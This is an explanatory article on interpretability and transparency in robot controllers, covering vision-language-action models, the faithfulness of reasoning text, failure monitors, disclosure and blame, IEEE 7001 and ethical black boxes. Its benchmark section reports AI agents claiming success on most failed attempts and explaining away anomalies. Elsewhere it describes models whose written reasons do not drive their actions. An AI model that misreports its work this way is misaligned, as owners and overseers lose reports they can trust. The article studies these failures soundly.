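The 99.6% figure is weaker support for this interpretation than it looks. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, so no later layer could bring the camera images back in. They report in their appendix that when they also reused the random noise from which the model starts its calculation, the output matched the old action exactly. A network that worked out the can's position afresh at every step would still have settled on a position by its final layers, so replaying those layers would send the arm to the old place too.

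The test with the moved object has the same weakness. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that, without injection, the real arm did reach for the object in its new position.

Unmodified robots provide better evidence. In a separate benchmark that shifts objects around, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Grant and colleagues also found that changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. Together, these results strongly suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on familiar positions, although results from the real arm show that it doesn't simply ignore where things are.

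The differences between models are partly real and partly due to how the models were tested. In SmolVLA, the action expert draws on the vision-language model in every other layer, so it can keep receiving information about the present scene. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low figure of 52.1% to this. But that figure is the average of two experiments, which gave 78.6% when they overwrote the action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote the vision-language model. SmolVLA's code also meant they could replace only part of what each layer passes on, so some live information always got through.

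GR00T's 57.0% is likewise an average of very different results, from 85.6% on one set of tasks to 33.3% on long ones, and the effect nearly disappears when measured by velocity. These numbers aren't enough to rank VLAs by how tied they are to fixed positions.

### How can an instruction be readable but barely matter?

Grant and colleagues used a probe on each model's late layers to identify, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of instruction the model had received. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

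A toy network with two activations shows how this can happen. Let *x* describe the scene, *y* be 1 for "soup" and 0 for "milk", and the movement be 3*x* + 0.01*y*. A probe can read *y* perfectly, but switching from milk to soup changes the movement by only 0.01. A probe measures whether information is present, while the size of that information's effect depends on the weights that later layers give it.

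Training can leave those weights small. *APT* (2026) gives the reason as an inequality:

*I*(*a*; ℓ | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

ℓ now stands for the instruction, *a* for the action and *v* for what the camera shows. Once the scene is known, the left side measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is. If every training scene with a soup can and a basket comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, and a network that ignores language predicts the action just as well. If four instructions are equally common in that scene, the right side is two bits, and ignoring them can make the predictions worse.

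*LangForce* (2026) tested whether a model could guess its task from what it sees by training one without any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traced this shortcut inside such networks. Visual cues that accompanied a task in training bias the early layers towards that task, and only some models correct the bias in later layers.

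Instructions do matter when the scene allows several tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects reveal the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene is used for ten different goals. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time on the first set without an instruction, but its success rate fell to 12.0% on the second.

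Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for smaller effects. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions, for example by using a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", naming an absent object, or deleting the text. To locate the effect, they used activation patching. They ran the network on the altered instruction, copied in one layer's activations from a run with the correct instruction, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement.

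The movement commands from both π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 changed little when the instructions used synonyms or named absent objects, but changed a lot when the text was missing and especially when directions were reversed. So the wording does affect the movements the models calculate. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't let a robot act on the altered instructions, so they can't say whether "left" would have sent it left. Their result is compatible with Grant and colleagues' because a movement command can change measurably without changing which task the robot completes.

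Patching every layer separately is slow, so the two researchers also tried a common gradient-based approximation. Its estimates correlated closely with the true effects for GR00T N1.7 (*r* = 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (*r* = 0.089), where some estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign. A developer who used only the approximation on π0.5 would look in the wrong layers.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues found the closest thing to an identifiable goal in these networks. When they replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, it completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. When they also added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of the vision-language model, it completed the task in 113. With a random direction, it did so in 6. But they had to calculate the direction from runs with the true instruction in the same scene, so the method can't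 discover a goal that isn't already known.

### What developers and users get today

The most practical result so far is a detector that warns when the robot is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trained one on the internal features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on what happens before a failure. It also classifies the failure as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp, and takes under a millisecond per step.

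Developers can set the detector's threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On tasks outside the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases. That is much better than earlier detectors (0% to 21%), but the limit may still not hold for a robot in an unfamiliar home.

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often the robot fails. The progress monitor detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If the robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, the monitor will raise 64 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If the robot fails in only 10, the monitor will raise about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and the robot's owner will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

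As rules of thumb for developers, Grant and colleagues also suggest that a robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a problem in the action expert, while one that never commits to a movement probably has a problem in the vision-language model. They derived these rules largely from disturbances they caused themselves, so the rules may work less well on natural faults.

Users have much less help than developers in understanding such a robot. An alarm or a progress bar could alert the owner of a medicine robot to check on it, but couldn't show that the robot has mistaken a rug for a drop in the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues' failure types come closest to an explanation, but a type such as "failed grasp" describes what is going wrong more than why.

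The computing resources needed to inspect a network vary enormously. The progress probe has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, while Grant and colleagues' entire study took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, more than a year on a single processor, and produced over seven terabytes of data. Some of this work has to be redone for each new setting. An autoencoder that accounted for 99% of the variation in X-VLA's first layer on one benchmark accounted for only 34% on another with a different robot. Anyone with enough access to inspect the activations can also change them, so an intruder could redirect a robot's arm without retraining the network.

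### Choosing a readable controller instead

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by writing the controller by hand, as R5's developers did. A safety inspector can then read a rule against driving off edges and check when it applies. A VLA has no such rule to read, and even 520 autoencoders did not produce one.

A readable plan is useful even if a neural network handles the robot's vision. When the medicine robot stops at the rug, its owner can see that the plan received "drop ahead", and she can move the rug without knowing how the network made the mistake.

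The argument for learned controllers is that nobody knows how to program some skills by hand. Podolinsky and colleagues say vision-language-action models excel at tasks such as tightening screws and assembling cardboard boxes. Grant and colleagues taught π0.5 seven tabletop tasks on a new arm from 335 demonstrations, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 trials without anyone programming how to grip a plush toy. They didn't test a hand-written controller on the same tasks, so their study can't show how much ability a robot would lose with a readable design. The loss may be smaller than it used to be, now that language models can write readable robot programs, as in the ASPIRE system.

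Programs like these suit jobs that divide into separate steps, such as carrying tablets around a flat. A robot that only does this has a handful of goals and many reasons to stop, so a readable controller helps its owner a lot and has few drawbacks. Most of the difficulty in folding laundry lies in continuous contact with the cloth, so a developer has good reason to use a VLA for the folding, but can still hand-write the rules for starting, stopping and staying away from people.

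## Can a robot's own account of its reasons be believed?

Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and their next step before each movement. Researchers call this text an embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer a question. Both developers and users can understand it. The owner of a medicine robot, for example, could read "there is a drop ahead, so I will stop" without learning to use a plan viewer. But the network has learned to produce plausible text, which may have little to do with why the robot stopped.

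### What the robot writes before it moves

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe the usual order. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, puts the next movement into words and notes where the relevant objects are. Only then does it output the movement. In symbols, the model works as

π(*z*, *a* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

where *o* is what the robot observes, *z* is the text, *a* is the action and π is the probability that the model gives to each output. The last term contains both *z* and *o*. The action can therefore depend on the text, on the camera images directly, or on both, and the formula doesn't settle the proportions.

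People can also correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2024 work that introduced the method, using human feedback to rewrite the chain raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

Writing all this text took about five seconds per step in Duan and colleagues' simulated tests of the original method. On average, 92% of the plan stays the same from one step to the next, so they reuse old text and update it in the background. This cuts the delay to 0.7 seconds, but the text can then lag behind the arm's movements, so a reader may get reasons based on a scene that has already changed.

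### Useful reasons and real reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning text can help a robot drive better and still give the wrong reason for a turn.

Their example is a self-driving car that meets a fallen tree. Its written explanation might be that the tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear and a dashed line allows the car to cross, so it will change lanes. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the camera image. If it changes lanes anyway, something else is the cause, perhaps a pattern the network learned on similar roads.

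Even if the vehicle no longer changes lanes when the tree is removed, this shows only that the tree affected the steering. The network may have used the tree separately to write the text and to steer. To find out whether the text affects the steering, researchers have to leave the tree in place and change the text.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text no longer treated the object as present, but the planned path did not always match the text. In one scene, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. They give examples of this mismatch but do not say how often it occurred.

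For the second test, they kept the images and edited the text. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

Δ = *d*(edited text) − *d*(paraphrase)

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one. The table expresses Δ as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The last column covers unedited runs in which the text announced a move to the left or right.

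| Model | Effect of a wrong decision in the text | Effect of deleting the text | Path ended on the announced side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (different scenes) | −1% | 7% | Too few cases |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but deleting the text affects the path more than reversing its meaning does. Agreement between text and movement is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the movement. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to the meaning of its text, but the side named in the text predicts where the path ends no better than chance. The text may influence speed more than steering, since the edits to it could change either.

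The coin-toss result may also exaggerate the problem. If a car announces a small move to the right on a road that bends left, it can do as it said and still end up on the left, which would count as a contradiction. But AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of its announcements were about full turns, where this kind of false contradiction is unlikely.

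### When does the text steer the robot?

In other experiments, the written reasoning clearly affected performance. Trinh and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm an instruction that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. The arm's success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, but remained 38 points below its level with a correct instruction. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, and its score for navigation decisions fell from 72% to 12%.

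*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found the opposite in driving models. Removing the reasoning, which the paper calls a by-product, barely changed the quality of the models' plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse.

The difference probably depends on whether the robot needs the text. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks in the same scene, so the camera image fitted all ten goals and only language distinguished them. On the road, a car's speed, route and camera images may determine most of its path before the model writes any text. For much the same reason, VLAs ignore their instructions when the scene reveals the task.

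Developers may even prefer text that can't be the cause. Lin and colleagues trained models to output the action first and the explanation afterwards:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*a* | *o*) × π(*z* | *a*, *o*)

In driving and in robot manipulation, models that produced the action before the reasoning did better than models that reasoned first and models that wrote no reasoning. Wulff and colleagues also got slightly more accurate movements with the action first, though only on one of their two measures. Reasoning written after the action may describe it well, but it cannot have caused the action.

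### Checking the chain link by link

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether a model's reasoning improves when its driving does. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes. One was trained on annotated demonstrations, and the other was trained the same way and then further trained by trial and reward. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning matched the camera image. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

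The further-trained version improved its sideways positioning most reliably when its text was also better than the older version's. But it often improved even when both texts were wrong about the scene or the older version's text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and positioning inconclusive, and 200 scenes split into so many categories are unlikely to settle the question.

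They then defined a score for individual texts. It divides the reasoning into a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a decision *z*₃, and tests five pairs. The failures in the table are illustrative.

| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Camera image *o* and description *z*₁ | A tree blocks the road, but the text describes a parked lorry |
| Description *z*₁ and justification *z*₂ | The text describes a tree, then justifies the move by a slow car |
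| Justification *z*₂ and decision *z*₃ | The lane is blocked, but the decision is to stay in it |
| Decision *z*₃ and path *a* | The decision is to change lanes, but the path goes straight on |
| Justification *z*₂ and path *a* | The text gives a reason to slow down, but the path speeds up |

Each check *R* gives 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the score is their product:

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) × *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) × *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) × *R*(*z*₃, *a*) × *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

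A single failure makes the whole score zero. Foutter and colleagues prove that passing is necessary for faithfulness. If each stage really produces the next and the action has no other source, a perfect checker will find every pair consistent. Passing is not sufficient, because a network can choose the lane change directly from the images and generate a matching explanation separately. Ruling that out would require overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" and confirming that the planned path turns right, whatever the cameras show. They consider such interventions generally impractical as a training target.

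Passing is necessary for a faithful account only if the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. Suppose the medicine robot mistakes a rug for a drop, writes "there is a drop ahead, so I will stop", and stops for that reason. Its text is faithful and would lead the owner to the problem, but it fails the first check because there is no drop. The score therefore measures both how faithfully the robot reports its reasons and how accurately it perceives its surroundings.

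### Training with a critic

Foutter and colleagues turned the five checks into a reward. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent, then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict the labels. They trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it for staying close to the human driver's path and for texts that Pinocchio rated consistent. The table gives results for about 20,000 new scenes from Germany.

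| Training | Consistent texts | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The paper reports these gains as 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness, but they are percentage-point gains in consistency. Gemini also graded the final results, so the model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. Gemini agreed with the majority verdict of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, which offers some reassurance. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two checks that involve the path. Rewarding expert-like reasoning worked better for describing the scene and for drawing a justification from it.

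The paper also reports that its model responded to rare events 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately and gave a matching reason in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

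The Pinocchio-trained model's text responded properly to the hazard in 18% of the 66 scenes, and its path did in 32%. If the two were unrelated, both would be correct in about four scenes by chance, which is close to the five that counted as successes. This test therefore gives little evidence that the model braked because of what it wrote.

### Does the robot do what it wrote?

A robot can also write a sensible plan and then do something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that planned to pick up soup but grasped the cream cheese instead. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements.

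Their remedy is a check that runs before the arm moves:

1. The model writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each.
4. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Suppose 20% of the sequences would fulfil the plan, and the checker accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 19% of all sequences are good and accepted, and 8% are bad and accepted, so the robot would carry out a good one about 70% of the time (0.19 / 0.27). The check can't help if none of the ten sequences is good.

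Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks. They ran all the tests in simulation, where a copy of the simulator could predict the outcomes. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital replica of its surroundings. The check does let the text determine which movements the robot makes, but a medicine robot that writes "stop for the drop" and stops at a rug would pass even though there is no drop.

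Duan and colleagues measured influence by cutting the reasoning short. They made the model act after only the first *i* parts of its text and compared the result with its usual action:

AF*ᵢ* = ‖*Aᵢ* − *A*‖₁

Here *A* is the action after the full text, *Aᵢ* is the action after the shortened text, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between them. A large value suggests that the missing text mattered. The version that updates its text in the background generally scored lower than the original, so the change that makes it faster also seems to make it somewhat less faithful.

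When the model wrote no reasoning, its action changed comparatively little. Duan and colleagues say this is because they built it on a model that acted without reasoning. The result also casts doubt on the higher scores in the middle of the chain. Half-finished text is an unusual input, so it may disturb the network more than no text does, regardless of what the missing part would have contributed.

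### "Task complete"

An owner who comes home to the message "tablets delivered" may care less about the robot's reasons than about whether the message is true. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such messages are true, using general-purpose AI models that controlled a simulated robot arm through software tools. Each of the 40 tasks contained a hidden trap, and to end an attempt, the model had to state whether the task was complete and why.

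On two visually subtle tasks, the agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts. In Clear Cover, the arm had to sort cubes into two boxes, one of which had a nearly invisible lid. In Fit Container, a phone had clear end caps that made it longer than it looked. The study tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Xie and colleagues don't say which of these models the 85% covers. That figure is also far higher than those from a comparison across all 40 tasks in the benchmark, where GPT-6.1-Sol had false-claim rates of 14% to 28%, depending on the software and instructions around it.

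In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the reasoning mentioned something odd and then explained it away. On Clear Cover, for example, the arm repeatedly stopped early as Opus 5.5 lowered a cube. The model's reasoning attributed this to the cube reaching the bottom of the box, and its final report described the cubes as "all resting flat and verified", although two of them were lying on the lid.

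These claims aren't necessarily lies, since a person with the same pictures might also miss the lid. But only 14% of the false claims were made after looking at the scene following the final release. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal, its success rate rose from 0% to only 13%. It was 88% when they told it the hidden cause.

False claims are common elsewhere too. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82% of failed attempts with the agent software Claude Code ended with the agent claiming success, as did 71% with Codex. *CodeActionBench* (2026) found lower rates of 15%, 34% and 27% for three agents.

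An owner needs a different number, the share of success claims that are true. In *CodeActionBench*, each agent made 75 attempts. The best, running OpenAI's Astra, correctly claimed 54 successes and falsely claimed 3, so its claims were right 95% of the time. The figure was 73% for each of the other two agents.

### What a log can add

R5's transparency feed is more closely connected to the robot's decisions than a generated sentence is. The line "Sleep: executing" appears because the planner has just run that part of the plan. A generated sentence is an output of the network, like the movement it explains, so someone has to check it against other evidence.

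A log of what ran can still mislead people about what happened in the world. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) describes agents that saw an open gripper in the log and concluded that they had placed an object successfully. The log was accurate, but an open gripper doesn't show where the object landed. In *RUIBench*, telling agents which of their actions had failed reduced false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed attempts.

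The sources are most useful together because each leaves a different question unanswered. The table reuses the example of the medicine robot at the rug, but with a less helpful sentence.

| Source | What the owner learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentence | "The hallway is blocked, so I am waiting." | Whether this is why the robot stopped |
| Log | The rule against driving off edges is active, and the floor sensor reports a drop | Whether there is a drop |
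| New camera image | A dark rug lies on a level floor | Which rule stopped the robot |

The sentence is quick to read and tells her roughly where to look. The log corrects the reason, and the image corrects the log.

An end-to-end network has no rules to log, but developers can still catch some false statements by recording its images, text, commands and measured movements. In one of Foutter and colleagues' scenes, a model trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist while its planned speed increased. A program could flag this mismatch by comparing the text with the planned speed, without access to the network's internals.

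Checking the robot's claims against the world also helps. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that received only the final images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims. Suppose a robot completes half of its tasks, reports every success and reports success on 82% of its failures. Then 55% of its success reports are true. If a second model catches 70% of the false reports and never rejects a true one, 80% of the remaining reports are true.

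Developers can also have a language model write the explanation from the log, as some debugging assistants do, and link each sentence to the log entries it relies on. If the explanation and the log conflict, the log is the more reliable record of what the software did.

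## How much should a robot disclose, and to whom?

A medicine robot could send out every sensor reading, log entry and camera image it produces. Its owner would have no use for most of this data, and a burglar who intercepted it could learn when she is asleep. Someone therefore has to choose who gets which information.

### Too much to read

Theodorou and colleagues warn that a system that shows everyone everything all the time may become unusable. They think a military robot should display and record as much as possible, because its user is a professional in a high-risk job. Someone who asks a robot receptionist for directions needs only a simple overview.

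Leaving technical details out of the owner's view works as long as the designer can predict which details the owner will need. A designer might reasonably class floor-sensor readings as technical and hide them, even though the owner needs them to understand why the robot has stopped at a rug.

### Companions that show their workings

Wortham and Theodorou suspect that transparency could make a companion robot worse at its job. They argue that people find a companion worth having when it seems to have interests of its own, because they feel valued when it chooses to spend time with them. Once an owner can see that the robot has no interests and exists only to keep her company, its attention may mean less to her.

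They also mention, as a counterexample, that having a television on in the corner gives people some of the comfort of company, even though everyone knows it is not an agent. They call their argument a hypothesis and planned to test it somewhere like a retirement home.

The R5 experiments took place elsewhere, but they offer little support for the hypothesis. Seeing the robot's plan did not lower people's ratings of its intelligence, and users of the phone app found R5 livelier and friendlier. However, people watched R5 for only a few minutes, and nobody was relying on it for company.

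In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with the humanoid robot Nao. Some of the children learned that Nao lacks human capacities such as emotions and self-awareness. They saw the robot as less human-like and trusted it less than the other children did, but felt just as close to it. If closeness is what makes a companion robot valuable, the disclosure did little harm. However, the study covered only a single session, and the children learned what Nao lacks rather than how it was making decisions.

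Even if the hypothesis is right, it isn't clear that designers should hide anything. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot whose usefulness depends on concealment is exploiting its user's feelings, which the EPSRC rule forbids. Concealment can also serve someone other than the user. Wortham and Theodorou describe robots that keep patients company while covertly monitoring their health. A patient who enjoys the company might object to the monitoring, but only if she knows about it.

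An owner who can find out what the robot is may still choose to play along with the illusion, as people do at the theatre.

### Private data and attackers

A transparency feed can reveal as much about the household as about the robot. If R5's "Detect Human" drive never runs, there may be nobody at home. A record of tablet deliveries could reveal an illness. Theodorou and colleagues warn that hackers could steal such data and that companies and governments could use it to profile people.

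They reply that secrecy is a poor form of security. A transparent robot may even be safer, because its owner or an engineer can notice when an intruder has changed its goals. They recommend that developers secure the data and tell users what the robot collects and how that data is used.

The reply is convincing for the robot's design, but less so for its live data. A maker can publish the first without the second. For example, the medicine robot's maker could explain the rule against driving off edges to everyone, but send live sensor readings only to the owner's phone.

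European privacy law uses "transparency" in another sense. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people in clear language how they process personal data. A company could thoroughly explain how it processes a robot's camera images without explaining any of the robot's movements.

### Who gets the blame?

Disclosure may also change who gets the blame. Suppose the robot's maker publishes a warning that the floor sensor misreads dark rugs. If the robot stops at a rug and the owner misses her medication, the maker can say that she knew about the problem and left the rug there. Even though the warning was accurate, it shifted part of the blame from the company that chose the sensor to the customer.

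Kim and Hinds's 2006 experiment, which drew on the observations of the hospital robot, varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour, across four conditions. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and other participants. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, this happened even when the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

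When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they didn't blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. These results don't support the fear that transparency shifts blame onto users, but they don't refute it either, because they don't cover blame of the manufacturer.

Later studies also found that people blame robots they see as autonomous. According to NC State, the 164 participants in a 2019 experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. It is less clear whether blaming the robot reduces blame for the humans involved. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine each contributed to the harm, and more blame for one went with less blame for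 the other. In *Hazardous machinery*, by contrast, people blamed "autonomous robots" more than "machines", but blamed the humans responsible for safety about equally in both cases.

Too little disclosure can also lead people to doubt the user. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed people videos in which a home healthcare robot gave a medication time that differed from the one its user remembered. When the robot was less transparent, viewers most often assumed that the user had misremembered. When it was more transparent, they were more likely to suspect that someone else in the household had changed the robot's information.

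The law limits how far a warning can protect a manufacturer. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which also covers software. Its preamble states that a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so the owner who ignored the warning about rugs might receive less.

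### A checklist for developers

Researchers who reviewed the evidence in 2019 found no general rule about how much a robot should disclose. In some studies, transparency hardly affected how people assigned credit and blame or how competent they thought the robot was. In others, it gave people a worse opinion of the robot. Explanations seemed to help more at critical moments than during normal operation. The reviewers also noted that a company has to pay for transparency without knowing whether it will benefit from it.

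They proposed that developers work through five steps:

1. Identify the legal and other general duties to disclose.
2. Find out what each group of people involved needs and expects.
3. Put the information in terms that each group can understand.
4. Test it with users.
5. Show users which transparency functions the robot has and how to use them.

The second step involves more people than a developer might expect. A care robot may have an elderly user, relatives who agreed to it, staff who work with it and a manager who bought it. The fourth step matters most for people with dementia and for autistic children, because explanations that work for other users may not work for them, and there was little evidence about which ones do.

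### Grading disclosure

A standard can specify how much a robot should disclose, and to whom, in terms an engineer can check. IEEE accepted standard 7001 in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). The levels below come from the 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues on the draft standard, so the final wording may differ.

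The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot gets a separate rating for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table summarizes the levels for two of these groups.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
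| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation | A timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

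Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are separate, so a designer can offer users a simulation instead of a manual. At level 1 for the public, a robot must be clearly recognizable as a machine and must identify itself at the start of an interaction. At level 2, lawyers must be able to read an assessment of the robot's ethical risks.

The working group set the higher levels beyond what most robots could do at the time. Its members disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or people need an explanation. An explanation is easier to use, but the system has to interpret events to produce it, which can introduce errors.

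### Rating the medicine robot

Suppose the medicine robot comes with a printed manual and a button that makes it explain its last action aloud. It also records video and keeps a timestamped log of its sensor readings, commands, movements, decisions and the reasons for them. The maker supplies software for viewing the log, but stores the log in its own format.

For its user, the robot meets levels 1 and 3. When it stops in the hallway, she can press the button and hear that the floor sensor signals a drop. She can't ask it about a situation in advance, as in Winfield and colleagues' care robot example, "What would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", because that would require level 4.

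For an accident investigator, the robot reaches only level 2. It records its decisions and the reasons for them, and there is a viewer for the log, but level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, and no robot can skip a level on this scale. Switching to a standard format would raise the rating from 2 to 5, so the current rating understates how much an investigator could learn from this robot.

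A rating can also overstate how transparent a robot is, because the assessor checks whether a function is present, not how often its answers are right. A neural network that gives a plausible but false reason for stopping could seem to meet level 3 for users. The standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but an assessor would have to test the explanations against the robot's actual decisions to know whether they are.

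The standard doesn't prescribe what level a care robot needs. Winfield and colleagues leave this to a risk assessment and give the example of an imaginary company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company aims for level 3 for investigators but leaves out the "why" function, because the cleaner does only a few things and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The medicine robot can stop for many unrelated reasons, so its maker couldn't use the same argument to leave out the function.

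A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual is enough to comply. Winfield and colleagues call it misleading to describe a system as "compliant" without giving its rating for each group.

### The ethical black box

Accident investigators can get a robot's log from an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. In his Robohub essay *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like it. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* makes the same proposal for all robots and some other AI systems.

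Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of a technical standard for the recorder. It stores three kinds of record:

- one about the robot, including its maker and the name and contact details of the person responsible for it;
- one about the recorder's contents, such as the dates of the oldest and newest entries;
- many about the robot's operation, which can include battery level, sensor readings, commanded and actual movements, sound, camera images, and decisions with their reasons.

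Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. This conflicts with another proposed use, in which the robot consults its recorder to answer "why did you just do that?" Data would then have to flow back to the robot, which would break the one-way rule, according to a footnote in the draft. A robot could avoid the conflict by keeping a second log for its own explanations.

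When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The recorder therefore reaches back

*D* = *C* / (*r* × *s*)

where *C* is its capacity, *r* the number of records per second and *s* the size of each record. With one 500-byte record per second, a 32-gigabyte memory card lasts about two years. If each record also contains a 100-kilobyte photograph, which takes up 200 kilobytes in the draft's text format, the card lasts less than two days. A robot that goes on working after an accident could erase the evidence before anyone asks for it. Photographs would also record far more of the owner's private life.

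The draft leaves two gaps that matter for accountability. First, almost every field about the robot's operation is optional, including its decisions and the reasons for them, so a recorder could follow the draft and still fall short of level 3 for investigators. Second, the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record. This number, calculated from the record's contents, reveals accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes, because someone who altered a record could calculate a new one.

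Who may read the recorder's data is also an open question. The recorder in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) is intended first for accident investigators, then for designers and operators who want to find faults. Winfield describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and its format. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) predicts that driverless cars, healthcare robots and toys will need separate standards.

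### Two staged accidents

Winfield's group tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers. The first took place in April 2022 in a studio flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. A neighbour found an elderly resident, "Ross", injured on the kitchen floor while his care robot, a Pepper, moved around aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when he stopped moving, but apparently hadn't.

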